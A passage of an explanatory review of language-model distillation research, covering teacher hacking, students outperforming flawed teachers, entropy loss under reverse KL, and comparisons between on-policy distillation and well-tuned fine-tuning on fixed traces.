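A student can also become a better imitator of its teacher while getting worse at the task. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. If $p_S^{(k)}$ is the student after $k$ steps and $\rho$ is the ideal behaviour, it occurs when

$$\text{dist}(p_S^{(k)}, p_T) \text{ falls while } \text{dist}(p_S^{(k)}, \rho) \text{ rises.}$$

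Researchers usually can't measure a student's distance from the ideal, so in this experiment they used a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model, the "oracle", as the ideal. They trained a smaller teacher and student on the oracle's responses to a set of prompts. The student then learned from the teacher alone, and the researchers tracked its distance from both the teacher and the oracle on new prompts.

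In the main experiment, on summarising news articles, the student trained for 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's responses. It kept getting closer to the teacher even on new prompts, where ordinary overfitting would have stopped its progress. But its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This rise disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every pass.

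The student therefore didn't have to write the text itself, as long as the text was new. Training on the fixed set for only one to three passes also avoided the problem. Adding responses for every prompt helped, but keeping the total number of responses the same and spreading them over fewer prompts made the problem worse. Fresh samples don't correct the teacher's own errors, though.

Tiapkin and colleagues also studied translation and instruction following, but not mathematics, and their students had at most 800 million parameters. Still, their results are a reason to avoid training for many passes on a small set of traces. The same caution applies to on-policy data that developers store and reuse to save money. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) warns that reuse makes the teacher's scoring errors persist. Its remedy, which gives less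 weight to attempts the student can learn little from, improved results by up to 2.7 points.

### A student that surpassed its teacher

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) deliberately damaged a teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B-Base too aggressively on GSM8K. A second copy of the base model then learned from this teacher on-policy and did better than it on all three tests:

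| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Damaged teacher | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |

Nie's explanation is that a teacher can provide good guidance on the next few steps even if its own solutions tend to go wrong. The student gets this guidance only at positions it reaches itself, so it avoids some of the places where the teacher fails.

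The result is weaker than it sounds because the student started out better than its teacher. After training, it scored only 1.8 points higher than the original model on GSM8K, which could easily be chance, and it scored lower on the other two tests. With a teacher that Nie had fine-tuned more gently, the student only matched the teacher's 51.2% on GSM8K. The experiment covers one very small model and one training task.

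The method was also unusual in that the student trained on short continuations the teacher wrote for the student's partial solutions. When the student was instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities one token at a time, its GSM8K score fell to 4.0%.

A student may also improve for reasons that have little to do with its teacher's knowledge. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) trained students only on attempts for which the teacher's scores contained noisy signals, and they improved about as much as students trained on all attempts. Xie and colleagues report that the study also recovered most of the gain by applying a fixed penalty to selected tokens that had low probability under the student model. If much of the benefit comes from discouraging such tokens, even a flawed teacher can be useful.

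### Where the teacher's guidance helps

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured whether a teacher's scores push the student towards correct answers. They had a student write 200 attempts at a question and picked two correct and two incorrect ones. At points where the attempts branched, they generated many continuations from each possible next token to estimate its chance of success. If $s_j$ is that chance for token $j$ and $\bar{s}$ is the student's average, the ideal update to the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to

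$$\pi_\theta(j)\,(s_j - \bar{s}).$$

They then calculated the cosine similarity between this ideal update and the one distillation would make. A negative value means the teacher would move the student in the wrong direction.

| Student and test | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, BoolQ | 0.001 | 0.058 |
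| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The guidance was better on incorrect attempts in every case, although the last difference could be due to chance. All the averages are close to zero because many of the teacher's preferences concern style, such as writing "four" instead of "4", and some push the student in the wrong direction. On a correct attempt, the student has little to gain, and these preferences make up more of the signal.

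The pattern also appeared in four AIME 2025 problems, but for one of them it was clear only at the choices that most affected success. Armandpour and colleagues suggest giving failing attempts more weight in training, but they didn't train any students this way, so the benefit is unproven. The proposal is compatible with the correctness filter, even though the filter discards failed attempts, because the filter applies to the teacher's attempts and the proposal to the student's.

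### Higher pass@1, but less coverage than the teacher

Yang and colleagues tested whether students match their teacher at pass@16 as well as at pass@1. The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 21.7% | 56.7% | 22.5% | 56.7% |
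| Teacher | 53.3% | 80.0% | 53.5% | 73.3% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 54.6% | 78.7% | 51.8% | 65.7% |
| Student after the modified method | 56.7% | 83.3% | 53.3% | 70.0% |

The student nearly matched or exceeded its teacher at pass@1 but trailed it at pass@16, by 7.6 points on AIME 2025. Its pass@16 still rose a great deal, so this isn't the kind of diversity collapse in which pass@k falls during training. But on one programming benchmark, the student's pass@16 fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.9%, while its pass@1 rose from 64.6% to 69.5%.

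Yang and colleagues traced the loss of variety to tokens on which teacher and student already nearly agree. Training on each of these tokens makes the student only slightly more certain, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the lost entropy. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student had almost no uncertainty at about 74% of its tokens, compared with 57% for the teacher.

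Their modified method estimates whether each update will raise or lower entropy. It leaves the updates that raise entropy alone and multiplies the others by

$$w_y = \frac{|p_T(y) - \pi_\theta(y)|}{p_T(y) + \pi_\theta(y)}.$$

If the student gives a token a 90% probability and the teacher gives it 95%, the update shrinks to about 3% of its size. If the student gives a token 5% and the teacher gives it only 0.1%, the update keeps 96% of its size, because the teacher's much lower probability is a real correction.

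The modified method raised pass@16 by 4.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.3 on AIME 2025, but these comparisons may not be reliable. Every pass@16 score in the table equals a whole number of problems out of 30, except the two for ordinary on-policy distillation. Yang and colleagues report using 128 attempts per problem, and averages over that many attempts would rarely be whole numbers. They may have scored some models differently. The gaps are also small, between half a problem and about two problems.

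### The divergence matters more than who writes the text

On-policy distillation usually trains on the student's own text with reverse KL, so either could cause a loss of variety. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* separates the two by training a small Qwen3 student on mathematics problems using all four combinations of text source and divergence. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of who wrote the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as the effect of the divergence.

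Reverse KL doesn't always lower entropy, as another way of writing it shows:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log p_T(v) - H(\pi_\theta).$$

The first term pushes the student towards tokens the teacher considers likely, and the second rewards it for staying uncertain. If the teacher spreads its probability widely, the first term has little effect and the student can end up more uncertain than the teacher. This happened in the paper's simplified model but not, on average, in its language models.

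The choice matters most in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with privileged information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or feedback. This information makes the teacher more certain, and the student copies that certainty. If the teacher is then updated to match the student, it starts the next round with less variety. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher always used the student's latest weights, but not when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's. When entropy didn't collapse, these choices changed performance by only a few points.

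Reverse KL can still give the best accuracy. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), another self-distillation method averaged 64.9% and 62.7% on two models with reverse KL, and 63.8% and 60.9% with forward KL. The study suggests that having the student concentrate on the teacher's main approach works well when the teacher's prompt has led it to a correct answer.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a compromise that uses reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL only at tokens where the teacher is uncertain. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a method of this kind raised the 4-billion-parameter student's pass@16 by 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.9 on AIME 2025.

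This compromise may reintroduce the teacher's errors. A teacher that ends a list too early 20% of the time is uncertain at that point, so the method could add forward KL where the error occurs. Li and colleagues found that a loss with as little as 5% forward KL was enough to pass on their artificial error. A loss that only compares probabilities can't distinguish a rare strategy from a rare mistake, so a student that learns more of its teacher's unusual strategies will probably learn more of its unusual mistakes too.

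### Well-tuned training on fixed traces

Xie and colleagues argue that much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation comes from comparing it with badly tuned alternatives. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of a base model into experts in mathematics, following instructions and querying databases. They then trained another copy to combine the experts' skills. With Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on fixed, correct traces recovered 98.2% of the experts' gains, and on-policy distillation recovered 97.9%. The on-policy run used 383 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning run used 26, not counting the compute used to generate the experts' traces.

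Fine-tuning needed careful preparation to do this well. The learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points. Removing incorrect traces improved its recovery by 6.5 to 7 points, compared with at most 1.6 points for the on-policy methods.

The researchers also repeated four published comparisons. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used only correct or successful traces for fine-tuning. The table shows how many points on-policy distillation led by:

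| Published comparison | Original lead | Lead after tuning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On-policy distillation kept a small lead in all four comparisons. Tuning accounts for only part of the change, since the researchers' first attempt to reproduce TCOD's fine-tuning result already scored 65.7%, compared with the published 28.8%. In three of the comparisons, they tuned on the same benchmarks they used to report results, although their main study used separate validation problems.

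The two methods differed more when the teachers were larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter experts and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning recovered 92.5% of the experts' gains and on-policy distillation only 77.4%. But fine-tuning lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by an average of 9.2 points, against 2.3 for on-policy distillation. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) suggests one reason on-policy students might learn less from a larger teacher. In its synthetic tasks, students learned a new procedure almost perfectly, but answered no more than about 30% of questions correctly when the answers depended on facts they didn't know.

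Xie and colleagues compare average accuracy, so their results don't show which method preserves more strategies. If accuracy is the only goal and the teacher and student share a base model, a developer who already has a good set of correct traces has little reason to use on-policy training. With a larger teacher, the choice depends on how much the student's other abilities matter.
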